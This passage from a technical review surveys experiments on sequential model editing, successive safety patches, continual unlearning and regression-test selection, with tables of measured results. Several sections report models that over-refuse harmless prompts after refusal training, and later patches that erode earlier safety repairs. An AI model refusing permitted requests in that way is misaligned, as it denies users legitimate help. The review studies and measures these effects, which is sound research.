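*Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested edited models on harder tasks, including solving math word problems and summarizing conversations. On LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, the first 50 edits with ROME or MEMIT did little harm. After 100 edits, scores fell on every task, and the decline sped up as edits accumulated.

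They attribute this to the condition number of the edited weight matrix. A matrix stretches some inputs more than others, and the condition number is the ratio of its greatest stretch to its smallest. When this ratio is high, a small change to the weights can cause a large error in a stored association. The 201st edit is therefore likely to do more harm than the first, even if both are the same size.

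In their measurements, the greatest stretch of MEMIT's combined weight change was 7.5 after 10 edits, 23.4 after 100 and 935 after 200. A straight line through the first two figures would have given about 41 after 200. A developer who saw little damage in the first 100 edits would have had no reason to expect such a jump, which is a reason to shorten testing intervals later in a series.

More recent work also finds that damage does not simply add up across edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links general abilities to the directions that the original weights stretch most. Repeated edits disrupted these directions, and the disruption closely tracked the model's collapse. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the main directions in a model's internal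 representations also shift as edits accumulate, so the total damage can exceed the sum of the damage from each edit alone.

Ma and colleagues report that larger models degraded more. After 300 MEMIT edits, GPT2-XL's scores had hardly changed, while those of LLaMA-2 and the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 were close to zero. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli had found the reverse when they compared GPT2-XL with GPT-J, which is four times its size. With MEMIT, GPT-J kept its scores on the language tasks, while GPT2-XL's scores gradually fell, and it lost the ability to recognize paraphrases long before its final collapse.

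| Comparison | Method and number of edits | Smaller model | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | MEMIT, 300 in sequence | GPT2-XL: little change | LLaMA-2 (7B) and LLaMA-3 (8B): near zero |
| Gupta and colleagues | MEMIT, up to 2,000 in sequence | GPT2-XL: gradual loss | GPT-J (6B): tasks largely preserved |
| Yang and colleagues | ROME, one edit per fresh model | GPT2-XL: 77 collapses | GPT-J (6B): 85; Llama-2 (7B): 21 |

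These findings need not conflict, because none of the comparisons varies only model size. The LLaMA models also differ from GPT2-XL in design and training. The choice of tasks may also favour the small model, because a model that can barely do a task before editing cannot get much worse at it. Ma and colleagues included Natural Questions, a test that Yang and colleagues did not give to GPT2-XL because the model's abilities were too limited. MEMIT edits also often fail on GPT2-XL, at least on hard cases, and an edit that barely works may do less damage.

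Developers therefore cannot reliably predict from a model's size how many edits it can withstand. Similarly, in the 2026 study of evidence and editing, MEMIT left the Qwen model with 60.5% on MMLU but reduced the Mistral model to chance. According to the paper, "which pairing holds up looks idiosyncratic rather than principled."

### Longer series with newer methods

The 2024 results no longer represent the best available methods. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) extended locate-then-edit methods to 10,000 edits, the same number that the batch-equivalent rule later withstood. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that when older methods were used to make 5,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the model's scores fell sharply on most general tasks. HiEdit's own method, which uses reinforcement learning to guide the edits, kept most scores close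 to the original model's after 10,000 edits and still performed well at 20,000.

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, take a different approach. Most editors add a change to the weight matrix. Their method, MOSE, multiplies the matrix by an orthogonal matrix *R*, which rotates or reflects the output without changing its length. If *K*₀ holds the old keys, *K*ₑ the keys of the new edits and *V*ₑ the desired new values, MOSE chooses the *R* that minimizes

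λ‖*RWK*₀ − *WK*₀‖² + ‖*RWK*ₑ − *V*ₑ‖².

The first term again preserves old associations, and the second makes the edit. Because *R* is orthogonal, the edited matrix has exactly the same norm and condition number as before. The table shows the results after 4,000 CounterFact edits on LLaMA3-8B.

| Method | Success on edited prompts (%) | Success on reworded prompts (%) | Locality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
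| ROME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PRUNE | 78.9 | 71.4 | 57.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 90.2 | 82.6 | 78.3 |
| MOSE | 98.9 | 98.6 | 89.7 |

The researchers also report that MOSE preserved 95.7% of general ability across four kinds of task. This evidence matters more than the constant norm, because reversing the sign of every weight would also leave the norm and condition number unchanged, yet it would reverse the sign of every value the matrix produces. Since MOSE keeps both numbers constant, developers can detect a regression only by testing the model's behaviour.

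In the MOSE experiments, AlphaEdit still succeeded on 90% of prompts after 4,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B. But in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, 1,000 AlphaEdit edits reduced a Qwen model to chance on MMLU, even though every edit had succeeded. The experiments used different models, settings and measures. A developer therefore can't rely on a published limit on edits and has to measure the limit on the model in question, with the software that will make the patches.

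The type of knowledge edited also matters. Xu and colleagues edited definitions of concepts as well as facts, and MOSE's success rate on LLaMA3-8B fell to 78.6% for the concepts. Ma and colleagues had found that general abilities also decline faster under concept edits. LLaMA-2's reasoning score fell from 75 after 20 ROME edits to concepts to 12 after 100, while its performance was still relatively high after 100 factual edits. Refusing dangerous requests resembles a concept more than a fact about one named person, so limits found in factual editing may be too optimistic for safety patches.

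### Successive edits to code models

Programming tasks provide a stricter test, because a computer can run the model's output. Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, edited three code-writing models with about 7 billion parameters each. The edits taught the models invented changes to Python functions, such as making the function that finds the largest number in a list also return that number's position. The researchers built a version of Python with these changes and ran the models' programs in it.

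The main measure, Pass@5, is the share of problems for which at least one of five attempts passes all the tests. The unedited models score 1.00. One set of problems involved the changed functions, and another involved only unchanged ones. The ranges in the table cover the three models.

| Method | Changed functions, one edit | Changed functions, successive edits | Unchanged functions, one edit | Unchanged functions, successive edits |
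|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.64–0.69 | 0.52–0.58 | 0.83–0.93 | 0.81–0.95 |
| A-GRACE | 0.62–0.66 | 0.02–0.61 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.00–0.95 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.63–0.68 | 0.26–0.42 | 0.80–0.92 | 0.33–0.40 |
| MEMIT | 0.23–0.58 | 0.00 | 0.28–0.81 | 0.00 |
| ROME | 0.26–0.55 | 0.00 | 0.36–0.75 | 0.00 |

GRACE, which keeps edits in a separate memory, was the only method that kept working on all three models. A-GRACE, which adds a trained component to help recognize when an edit applies, did well on one model but ruined the other two. A developer who had tested A-GRACE only on the model where it did well would have reached the wrong conclusion about the others.

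Some collapsed models still passed a superficial check. After successive edits with the PMET method, one model endlessly repeated "def", the Python keyword that begins a function. Python can read such a string as a valid name, so the model's output for every problem passed the check for valid code but failed the tests of what the code did. An automatic format check can miss collapse in a chat model in the same way.

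A passing program did not always show that an edit had worked. In a separate analysis of single edits, Chhetri and colleagues used problems that the models had previously solved with the function in question. With GRACE, CodeLlama passed 41% of them, but it used the changed function correctly in only 13%. In the other 28%, its solution avoided the function. When the researchers wrote problems that required the changed function, no method passed more than 20%. The finding agrees with *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024), which reports that methods that leave the weights unchanged preserve general abilities but often fail to recall an edit when the question's format changes.

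### Different checks for sudden and gradual damage

A disabling edit can occur at any point in a series, so the company with 20 patches would need to test the model after each one. Measuring perplexity on 50 sentences takes little enough compute to do this, and reading a few generated replies would reveal output such as the repeated "def". If the model fails, the company can apply the latest patch to a copy of the original model to see whether that patch is harmful by itself, as Gupta and colleagues did with single edits.

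Detecting gradual damage requires larger tests that compare the model with a fixed baseline. In the experiments, the damage appeared as worse answers to neighbouring prompts, the loss of earlier edits and lower performance on harder tasks such as Natural Questions. No single measure always showed the damage first. The neighbourhood score fell early under ROME, but locality stayed normal in the three models whose MMLU scores dropped to chance.

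The number of patches that would cause such damage in a commercial model is unknown. The models in these experiments had at most 13 billion parameters, and most series were far longer than 20 edits. But one safety patch may require many more weight changes than one factual edit. The method of Hsu and colleagues, for instance, repairs toxic output one sentence at a time, so correcting a whole pattern of behaviour could take hundreds of changes. The experiments tested the edited models on facts, language tasks and code, but not on whether they still refused dangerous requests.

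## Experiments with successive safety patches and unlearning requests

Few researchers have measured whether a model stays safe through a series of changes. The experiment closest to the company's situation used three safety patches. Unlearning experiments have tested up to 300 requests in a row, and they help explain why a later change can do more harm than an earlier one.

### Three patches on one model

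Arif and colleagues used learned prefixes to patch Llama-2-7B for three faults in turn: toxic text, gender bias and compliance with harmful requests. In the sequential version, they trained one prefix on toxicity, then on bias and finally on harmful requests. In the stacked version, each fault had its own prefix and the model used all three together. In the merged version, they averaged the numbers in three separately trained prefixes.

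The experiments measured toxicity on 120 prompts chosen to provoke it, bias on 144 prompts about professional life, and safety on 77 harmful requests. A lower bias score means less gendered language.

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Toxic rate (%) | Bias score | Safe responses to harmful requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 100 | 0.66 | 10 |
| Sequential | 85 | 0.18 | 94 |
| Stacked | 93 | 0.22 | 100 |
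| Merged | 99 | 0.56 | 8 |

The toxicity patch alone had reduced the toxic rate to 43%. The two later patches undid about three quarters of that improvement in the sequential version and almost nine tenths in the stacked one. A developer who tested only the newest patch would have seen safe responses to 94% or 100% of harmful requests.

A shorter run with only the first two patches gives an idea of how the loss built up. After sequential training on toxicity and bias, the toxic rate was 58% and the bias score was 0.03. In the run with the third patch, both were worse, at 85% and 0.18. The comparison is approximate because the two runs used slightly different training settings.

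The return of toxicity did not show up in perplexity. On the toxicity prompts, perplexity was 7.4 for the sequentially patched model and 10.0 for the unpatched one, so the patched model's text looked more fluent, but fluent text can still be toxic. Perplexity rose on the other two sets of prompts (from 3.6 to 10.3 on the harmful requests), which the researchers interpreted as a loss of quality. That rise would have led a developer to suspect the newer patches rather than the toxicity patch.

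Arif and colleagues also tried replay, which means mixing examples from an earlier repair into the training for a new one. They recommend sequential training with replay as the best compromise for two patches. Replay improved the bias score from 0.09 to 0.03 and made the text more fluent, but it did little to protect the toxicity repair, since the toxic rate was 58% with or without replay.

The experiment covers one small model from 2023 and one order of patches. The paper describes stacking in two ways. In the main text, the researchers freeze the first prefix and train the second with the first in place. In the appendix, they train each prefix independently and combine them when the model is in use, so no patch can adapt to the others. The stacked result may therefore be weak evidence about patches trained to work together.

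Another table in the paper gives a toxic rate of 18.3% for Llama-2-7B after a toxicity patch, compared with 43% in the three-patch experiment. The number of responses per prompt may explain part of the gap. The three-patch experiment used 25, while a test of random seeds that includes the 18.3% figure used five. If one toxic response is enough to count against a prompt, sampling more responses raises the rate. Developers should keep the number of responses fixed when they compare versions.

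The main finding holds despite these uncertainties. The rise from 43% to 85% amounts to about 50 of the 120 prompts. By contrast, the merged patch's apparent harm to refusals, from 10% to 8%, amounts to about two of 77 prompts.

### Side effects of a single patch

Even one patch can damage an unrelated ability. Arif and colleagues gave three models a toxicity patch and tested them on MMLU before and after.

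| Model | Toxic rate (%) | MMLU (%) | MMLU computer-security questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5 → 18.3 | 45.7 → 45.1 | 60 → 56 |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.8 → 23.3 | 66.0 → 65.9 | 79 → 79 |
| Aya-23-8B | 88.3 → 1.7 | 49.4 → 44.0 | 66 → 52 |

Llama-3 lost almost nothing. Aya-23, a multilingual model, lost 5.4 points overall, including 14 on computer security and 11 on world religions, but only about two on high-school mathematics. A developer would have no reason to expect an edit targeting toxic language to damage computer security in particular. The researchers suggest that Aya-23's losses resulted from reaching a very low toxic rate. This explanation fits the pattern across these three models, but the comparison was not controlled.

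The smallest differences in the table mean little, because a second set of MMLU results in the same paper lists the unpatched Llama-3 at 58.6% instead of 66.0%. That gap is much larger than the 0.1-point drop apparently caused by the patch.

### Successive fine-tuning and lost refusals

Developers also retrain models for reasons other than safety, as OpenAI did in most of its major updates to GPT-4o. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested how such training affects refusals. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in succession: writing code, summarizing German text and answering science questions. They tried all six orders and tested each model on 240 harmful requests.

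Both models complied with more harmful requests at the end of every series than at the start. The average compliance rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order of the updates. Training on science questions raised Llama's rate by 4.6 points when it came first and by an average of 17.3 points when it came last. A developer therefore can't assume that an update's side effects on the original model will be the same later in a series.

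The researchers then added 500 replayed examples to each round of training: 350 harmful prompts and 150 harmless prompts that looked suspicious. They used these examples in two ways. One method trained the model on written responses that refused the harmful prompts and answered the harmless ones. The other trained it to reproduce the original model's output scores on the same examples. The table gives averages over three orders. The harmless requests come from XSTest, a set of prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

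| Training | Mistral: complies with harmful requests (%) | Mistral: refuses harmless requests (%) | Llama: complies with harmful requests (%) | Llama: refuses harmless requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Three tasks, no replay | 69.6 | 2.8 | 38.3 | 3.5 |
| Written responses | 1.0 | 28.0 | 1.2 | 24.9 |
| Original output scores | 46.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
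| Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 1.4 | 10.5 |

Training on written responses almost eliminated harmful compliance, but both models then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. On a harder set of harmless prompts, Mistral's refusals rose from 13% to 66%. Reproducing the original scores had few side effects, which makes it a reasonable way to keep a good model as it is. It is a poor way to repair a bad model because it also preserves the original model's faults. Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests under this method.

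The ordinary task scores did not reflect these refusals. Mistral's average code score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 under every method. Testing only harmful requests would have been just as misleading, because the most over-cautious model would have ranked first. The three-patch experiment has this gap, so its 100% score for safe responses does not rule out a model that refuses nearly everything.

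Models over-refuse because training on one prompt also affects similar ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked refusal probability while training a small Qwen model to reject toxic prompts. The model began refusing harmless prompts early in training. The paper explains that a model learns to refuse toxic prompts as a group because they resemble one another, and this spreads to harmless prompts that the model represents similarly. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also found that adding too many safety examples made models reject harmless queries.

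Changing the mix of examples can reduce the problem. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, Mistral's refusal rate on the hard harmless prompts was 11 to 15 points lower, and its compliance rate on the harmful requests was one to six points higher. They tried this with only two orders.

Inspecting the model's internals could not replace these tests. Earlier research had linked refusal to one direction in a model's internal activity, found by comparing its average activity on harmful and harmless prompts. After Mistral was trained to reproduce the original scores, this direction was almost unchanged (a similarity of 0.976, where 1 means identical), yet the model complied with 46.7% of harmful requests. After training on written responses, the similarity was 0.718 and the model complied with 1.0% of harmful requests.

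An older experiment comes closer to testing a series of safety patches while checking for over-refusal. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) trained a model against three categories of harm in succession: drugs and weapons, then animal abuse, then misinformation. It measured harmful responses, refusals on XSTest and conversation quality at each step. These measures would show whether a patch reduced harmful responses by making the model refuse too much or write badly.

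### Why a later unlearning request can do more harm

Unlearning involves longer series of requests. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of a model that loses 3% of its usefulness at each step. After 20 steps it would keep 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. The 3% is assumed rather than measured, and the survey notes that the loss per step is often much greater. The calculation also assumes the same percentage loss at every step.

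Experiments suggest that later unlearning steps can change a model more than earlier ones. Gradient ascent, a common unlearning method, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less likely. Suppose a model answers yes or no and gives the unwanted answer with probability *p*. Gradient ascent reduces log *p*, whose slope with respect to the model's internal score for that answer is 1 − *p*. If *p* is 0.9, the first adjustment has a strength of 0.1. If an earlier request on a related topic has already reduced *p* to 0.6, the first adjustment has a strength of 0.4, which is four times as large even though the model has already partly unlearned the answer.

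Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, call this effect cascading degradation. They prove a version of it for a simple classifier and two related datasets. Unlearning the second dataset changes the classifier more if it has already unlearned the first. The difference exceeds *TC*√*n*, where *T* is the number of training steps, *n* the number of examples and *C* a positive constant that depends on the data. They measure the change by its effect on the classifier's scores for the data, so the proof alone does not show that a language model loses other abilities.

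Researchers made a language model unlearn five groups of facts in succession. The facts came from TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Before each request after the first, the model already gave the answers to be forgotten a lower probability than at the start. For comparison, the researchers applied each request to a fresh copy of the model, adjusting the strength so that the copy forgot roughly as much as the model in the series. The successive requests reduced the model's usefulness more than the separate ones did, and the damage per request grew as the series went on.

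This suggests that safety patches are riskiest when they repeatedly target the same topic. A second patch against weapons requests, trained as intensively as the first, could overcorrect a model that already refuses most of them. No experiment here tests this directly.

### Four requests, 25 requests and 300 requests

A model that does well after the first unlearning request may do worse after later ones. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) applied four successive requests to a model trained on news articles. It compared SimNPO, a standard unlearning method, with versions that also push apart the model's internal representations of unwanted and retained text. The table shows how much of the retained knowledge the model could still produce.

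| Method | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.475 | 0.406 | 0.414 | 0.298 |
| With weak separation | 0.473 | 0.415 | 0.103 | 0.061 |
| With full separation | 0.423 | 0.405 | 0.441 | 0.410 |

After one unlearning request, the version with weak separation looked as good as SimNPO and better than the version with full separation. By the third request, it had lost most of the knowledge it was supposed to keep. Full separation protected that knowledge, but the forgetting score for that version fell from 0.839 to 0.604 over the series, so the later deletions were less complete.

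*FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied much longer series of unlearning requests. With plain gradient ascent, Llama-3-8B quickly lost accuracy on both the unwanted and the retained material within 25 requests, so the model was failing in general rather than forgetting selectively.

They then ran up to 300 unlearning requests on a synthetic set of personal, copyrighted and harmful texts. Their method, FIT, skips parts of a request that repeat earlier ones, chooses a gentler or stronger unlearning method for each request, and updates only the quarter of the model's layers most relevant to it. ALKN, by Wuerkaixi and colleagues, unlearns partly forgotten material less strongly and steers different requests towards different weights.

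The researchers compared each result with a reference model that had never learned the unwanted texts. If *R* is a model's score on the retained material and *R*₀ the reference model's score, retained utility is

max(0, 1 − |*R*/*R*₀ − 1|).

A value of 1 means the two scores match. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. NPO+KL is a gentler variant of gradient ascent that also keeps the model's output on retained text close to what it was before.

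| Method | Retained utility, 60 requests | Retained utility, 300 requests | MMLU, 300 requests (%) | Math word problems, 300 requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0 | 58.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO+KL | 0.68 | 0.60 | 61.2 | 53.0 |
| ALKN | 0.80 | 0.62 | 62.2 | 57.1 |
| FIT | 0.88 | 0.71 | 65.6 | 57.0 |
| FIT with one fixed unlearning method | 0.82 | 0.07 | 62.4 | 14.1 |

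The model in the last row had lost almost all of its retained utility and most of its ability to solve math problems, but its MMLU score was less than four points below the reference, so a developer who relied on MMLU could easily have accepted it. Even with FIT, the model scored near normal on both general tests but showed a clear loss of the retained texts, which resembled the deleted material more closely than the tests did.

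A model's usefulness can collapse and then partly recover over a series of requests. Gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained examples gave a retained utility of 0.01 after 60 requests and 0.48 after 300. A developer therefore can't reliably estimate results for untested versions by interpolating between two tests. The point at which a method fails also depends on the model. After 60 requests with plain gradient ascent, Llama-3-8B scored zero while Qwen3-14B still scored 0.68, though Qwen3-14B also reached zero by 180 requests.

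### Protecting earlier deletions

In the unlearning experiments, models most often lost knowledge they were meant to keep, especially knowledge similar to the deleted material. In the patching and fine-tuning experiments, they most often lost earlier safety behaviour. Restoring that behaviour by training on refusals usually led to over-refusal.

Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, found that image classifiers became worse at forgetting as requests accumulated, and sometimes recovered data deleted in earlier requests without seeing it again. They attribute this to successive requests pushing the weights in shared directions. In a simplified linear model, each request multiplies what has already built up in those directions by at least 1 + ρ, where ρ is a small positive number. If ρ is 0.1, 20 requests multiply it by at least 6.7.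 To keep the weights from growing without limit, later updates must either become weaker in those directions or cancel earlier ones. The experiments cover only image classifiers, but they give a reason to re-test old deletions as well as new ones.

Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, try to prevent such interference. After each request, their method records the inputs that the deleted material produces at each layer and summarizes their main directions in a matrix *V*. It then replaces each later update *G* with

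*G*(*I* − *VV*ᵀ),

where *I* is the identity matrix. This removes the part of the update that would alter the layer's response to the recorded inputs. For example, if the recorded direction is (1, 0) and the new update is (3, 4), the method applies (0, 4). The update then has no effect on an input of (1, 0).

The researchers tested the method on TOFU with five unlearning requests, each covering two invented authors. The table shows the usefulness of Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 0.667 before unlearning. For the last row, the researchers trained the model to reply that it did not know the answer.

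| Unlearning method | After request 1 | After request 5 | After request 5, with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.641 | 0.224 | 0.566 |
| NPO | 0.658 | 0.456 | 0.571 |
| SimNPO | 0.613 | 0.554 | 0.600 |
| "I don't know" | 0.634 | 0.056 | 0.477 |

Of these methods, "I don't know" training is the most like a safety patch that teaches refusals. Usefulness barely fell after the first request, but it was down to 0.026 by the third. In a second test, with facts about real people, usefulness under the same method ended at 0.559, so the collapse is not inevitable. Still, a developer who adds refusals in several rounds has good reason to check the model's answers to ordinary questions after each round.

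Projection slowed the losses but did not stop them. It also uses up capacity, because each request can add up to 256 protected directions per layer and the method never releases any. If every request added all 256, a layer with 2,048 inputs would have no free directions after eight requests, well short of the company's 20 patches. Storing fewer directions leaves more room but weakens the protection. The test used one random seed, and neither model had more than 3 billion parameters. *Rotation Control Unlearning* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) pursues a similar aim by keeping the updates for successive requests perpendicular to one another, without needing examples of retained data.

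The two comparisons give conflicting results for ALKN. In the *FIT to Forget* experiments, its retained utility was 0.62 after 300 requests. When Belieni and colleagues tested it on TOFU, its usefulness fell to 0.084 after two requests and 0.040 after five. The models, data, request sizes and measures all differ, and each team was comparing ALKN with a method of its own. As with factual edits, neither result can be used to predict how another model will behave.

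### Alternatives to a chain of updates

Some of the damage comes from making changes one after another. To avoid this, Ren and colleagues suggest going back to the original model each time and unlearning all the requests together. This may take less work than it seems, since research they cite found that a random 5% of the unwanted data could work about as well as the full set. *ICCU* (2026) describes a compromise in which the developer collects requests and processes them in periodic rounds. It also sets a useful standard, that the order of requests should not affect the model's final behaviour. Arif and colleagues tried their three patches in only one order, so they have not shown whether the patches meet this standard.

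Batching reduces safety because a known fault stays in place until the next round. The developer also has to re-test every earlier repair. A model rebuilt from the original contains a new version of each one, so good results from the previous model no longer count as evidence.

Another approach leaves the weights alone. *CURaTE* (2026) blocks queries that match stored requests and reports nearly perfect preservation of the model's knowledge after a long series of requests. However, the unwanted knowledge remains in the model, and the protection depends on recognizing each query. O3, an older method tested by Belieni and colleagues, also keeps the original weights and uses a detector to decide how strongly to apply a trained unlearning component. On TOFU, it preserved nearly all of the 3-billion-parameter model's usefulness, but after five requests its score for exact memorization of the answers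 it was meant to forget was still 0.91, compared with 0.99 for the original model. The researchers think the detector missed many of the relevant questions. GRACE had a similar weakness with reworded prompts.

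## Software experiments on test selection and testing frequency

Running all 60 evaluations after each of the company's 20 patches would be cautious but expensive. Software engineers face the same problem, and since the 1990s researchers have measured how many faults engineers miss when they run fewer tests or test less often. In much of this work, researchers plant faults in programs so they can count how many each policy misses.

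### When skipping tests pays

Leung and White (1991), in *A cost model to compare regression test strategies*, worked out when running a selection of tests is cheaper than running them all. Let *N* be the number of tests in the suite and *n* the number selected. If *s* is the average cost of analysis per selected test, and *r* the average cost of running one test and checking its result, selection pays when

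*sn* < *r*(*N* − *n*).

The left side is the cost of choosing the tests, and the right side is the cost of the tests the engineer can skip. Suppose the company has 60 evaluations that each cost $50 to run and check. Selecting 20 of them saves 40 × $50 = $2,000, so the analysis can cost up to $100 per selected evaluation. A method that leaves out fewer tests has to be much cheaper. Selecting 50 evaluations saves only $500, which lowers the limit to $10 per selected evaluation.

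This condition ignores the cost of missed faults. Malishevsky, Rothermel and Elbaum, in *Modeling the cost-benefits tradeoffs for regression testing techniques* (2002), extended the model to include fault detection. A simple version of their correction adds the expected cost of missed faults to the left side. If the analysis for the 20 evaluations costs $200, the company saves $1,800. But if a broken refusal that goes unnoticed would cost it $100,000, skipping the other 40 evaluations saves money only when the chance of missing such a fault is below 1.8%.

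### The conditions for safe selection

Rothermel and Harrold set three conditions for the guarantee behind safe selection. The old version must have given the correct output on every test. The engineer must be able to identify obsolete tests, whose inputs or expected outputs no longer fit the specification. Everything other than the code that could affect the output must stay the same between the two rounds of testing.

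Under these conditions, a test that now fails must produce a different output than before, which can happen only if it runs new or changed code, or used to run code that has since been deleted. Selecting every test that runs or used to run such code therefore catches every fault that the full suite would catch. The selection usually includes some unnecessary tests, because running a changed line does not always change the output. No procedure can pick out exactly the tests that reveal faults, so a safe method has to run some extra tests.

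The last condition is the hardest to meet. If a program moves to a computer with less memory, a test can fail without running any changed code. Timing and randomness can cause similar failures, which is a concern for language models because their output is often partly random.

Rothermel and Harrold's *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (1997) turns this reasoning into an algorithm, which their tool DejaVu uses. The algorithm maps the possible paths through the old and new versions of a program and follows both maps from the start. Where the statements differ, it selects every test that reached that point in the old version.

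One of their examples is a short procedure that computes an average. It has three tests: an empty file, an invalid entry of −1, and the numbers 1, 2 and 3. If an engineer changes the error branch, the algorithm selects only the second test. It selects the first and third for a change to the statement after the main loop, and all three for a change to the opening statement.

### Five techniques on nine programs

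Graves and colleagues compared safe selection with the alternatives on nine C programs. Seven had 138 to 516 lines of code and contained planted faults. Another, called space, had about 6,200 lines and contained faults found during or after its development. The largest was a 49,000-line part of an Internet game.

The researchers tested five techniques: retest-all, safe selection with DejaVu, minimization, random selection, and dataflow selection, which picks tests that use values affected by the change. For each program version, they applied the techniques to 200 test suites. Half systematically covered the program's code or functions, and the other half were random collections of the same size.

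Safe selection found every fault that the full suites could reveal, as the theory predicts, and ran a median of 60% of the tests. *An Empirical Study of Regression Test Application Frequency* (Kim, Porter and Rothermel, 2005) gives the average as 68%. The saving depended heavily on the program. Safe selection ran about 5% of the tests for the game but 99% for one of the small programs, where it was hardly worth using.

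Random selection did nearly as well with almost no analysis. A random quarter of the tests had a median effectiveness of 88%. When random selection could use as many tests as safe selection, it detected faults at least 96.7% as often in half of the program versions with the systematic suites, and at least 89% as often in half of them with the random suites.

Random selection works better when many tests can reveal the same fault. In the experiment, the median share of tests that revealed a fault was below 7%, which could still be a dozen tests in a suite of 200. When only one of the company's 60 evaluations measures a behaviour, a random selection that omits that evaluation cannot detect a regression in the behaviour.

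Minimization chose a single test in 84% of cases and found a median of 16% of the faults that the full suite would have found. To see whether its analysis was worthwhile, Graves and colleagues calculated how many more tests a random selection would need to match it. They found that it needed 2.7 more for the systematic suites and 4.65 more for the random ones, so about four to six random tests were as good as the one that minimization usually chose.

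This result is an average over very different programs. With 2.7 extra tests on the systematic suites, random selection did better in 85 program versions and minimization in the other 85. But minimization did better in 30 of the 33 versions of `space`, while random selection did better in 36 of the 41 versions of `tcas`, the smallest program. It is hard to know in advance which method is better for a given program.

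### Letting changes accumulate

Engineers can also save money by testing less often. Kim and colleagues studied this by varying the testing interval from one change to ten. They used the seven small programs and space, and merged each program's single-fault versions into every possible combination of up to ten faults. The program tcas had 12 single-fault versions, which gave 66 versions with two faults and 4,082 versions in total. Across the eight programs, the team ran and evaluated 20,004,600 test suites.

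A test counted as detecting a fault if it reached the faulty code, the fault altered the program's internal state, and the final output differed from the correct version's. The table gives medians, with faults found as a share of those the full suite could detect. In the columns for longer intervals, the minimization figures are for ten changes and the other figures are for all intervals combined.

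| Method | Tests run, one change (%) | Tests run, longer intervals (%) | Faults found, one change (%) | Faults found, longer intervals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DejaVu (safe) | 66.5 | 97.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Minimization | 0.4 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 60.0 |
| Random quarter | 25 | 25 | over 90 | 96.8 |

DejaVu soon selected almost every test because each change added tests to the selection. If every change affected a random two thirds of the tests, two changes would together affect 89% and four would affect 99%. TestTube, a less precise safe tool, selected 91.8% of the tests at first and 99.3% later.

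Under Leung and White's condition, a tool that selects 66.5% of the tests saves effort overall if its analysis takes less than about half as much effort per selected test as running the test. If the tool selects 97.4%, the analysis must take less than 3% as much effort per selected test. Safe selection is therefore most useful to engineers who test after every change or two.

Testing less often still reduces the total work. Running 66.5% of the suite after each of ten changes takes as much work as 6.65 full runs, while testing only after the tenth change takes one full run. But with the single run, a fault from the first change stays in the program until the tenth, and the engineer then has ten changes to investigate.

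Minimization improved sharply with longer intervals between test runs, though it still ran only four or five tests after ten changes. Kim and colleagues say the reason for such a large effect is unclear. One possibility is that a test chosen for one change also runs code affected by others, which is likely in a small program. If each test had a 16% chance of finding any given fault, five tests would have a 58% chance of finding it, close to the observed 60%.

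The scoring may also have made every partial selection look better at longer intervals. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the third requirement compares the outputs of the correct program and the version with all its faults. A test could therefore get credit for a fault whose effect disappeared before the output, if another fault made the output wrong. This could happen only in versions with several faults, so longer intervals would give it more chances to happen.

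Random selection became more dependable as changes accumulated. With one change, a random subset might find nearly all the faults or very few, but the range narrowed when more changes were made between tests. The overall median of 96.8% for a random quarter of the tests should not reassure an engineer who tests after every change, because only 77 of the 14,289 versions in the experiment had a single fault. Three small programs, each with 12 single-fault versions to combine, supplied 86% of the versions.

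The experiment also counts every change as a fault, so an interval of ten changes contains ten faults. Most changes to real software are harmless, so a company that tested after ten changes would usually be looking for one or two faults. That is closer to the experiment's short intervals, where minimization did worst.

### Faults that hide one another

Even the full suite found a smaller share of the faults as changes accumulated, with a median of 88.9% after ten changes. Kim and colleagues had expected a decline, because one fault can hide another. For example, if one fault adds 5 to a total and another subtracts 5, the output is correct. A fault can also send the program down a different path, so that a test never reaches the second fault.

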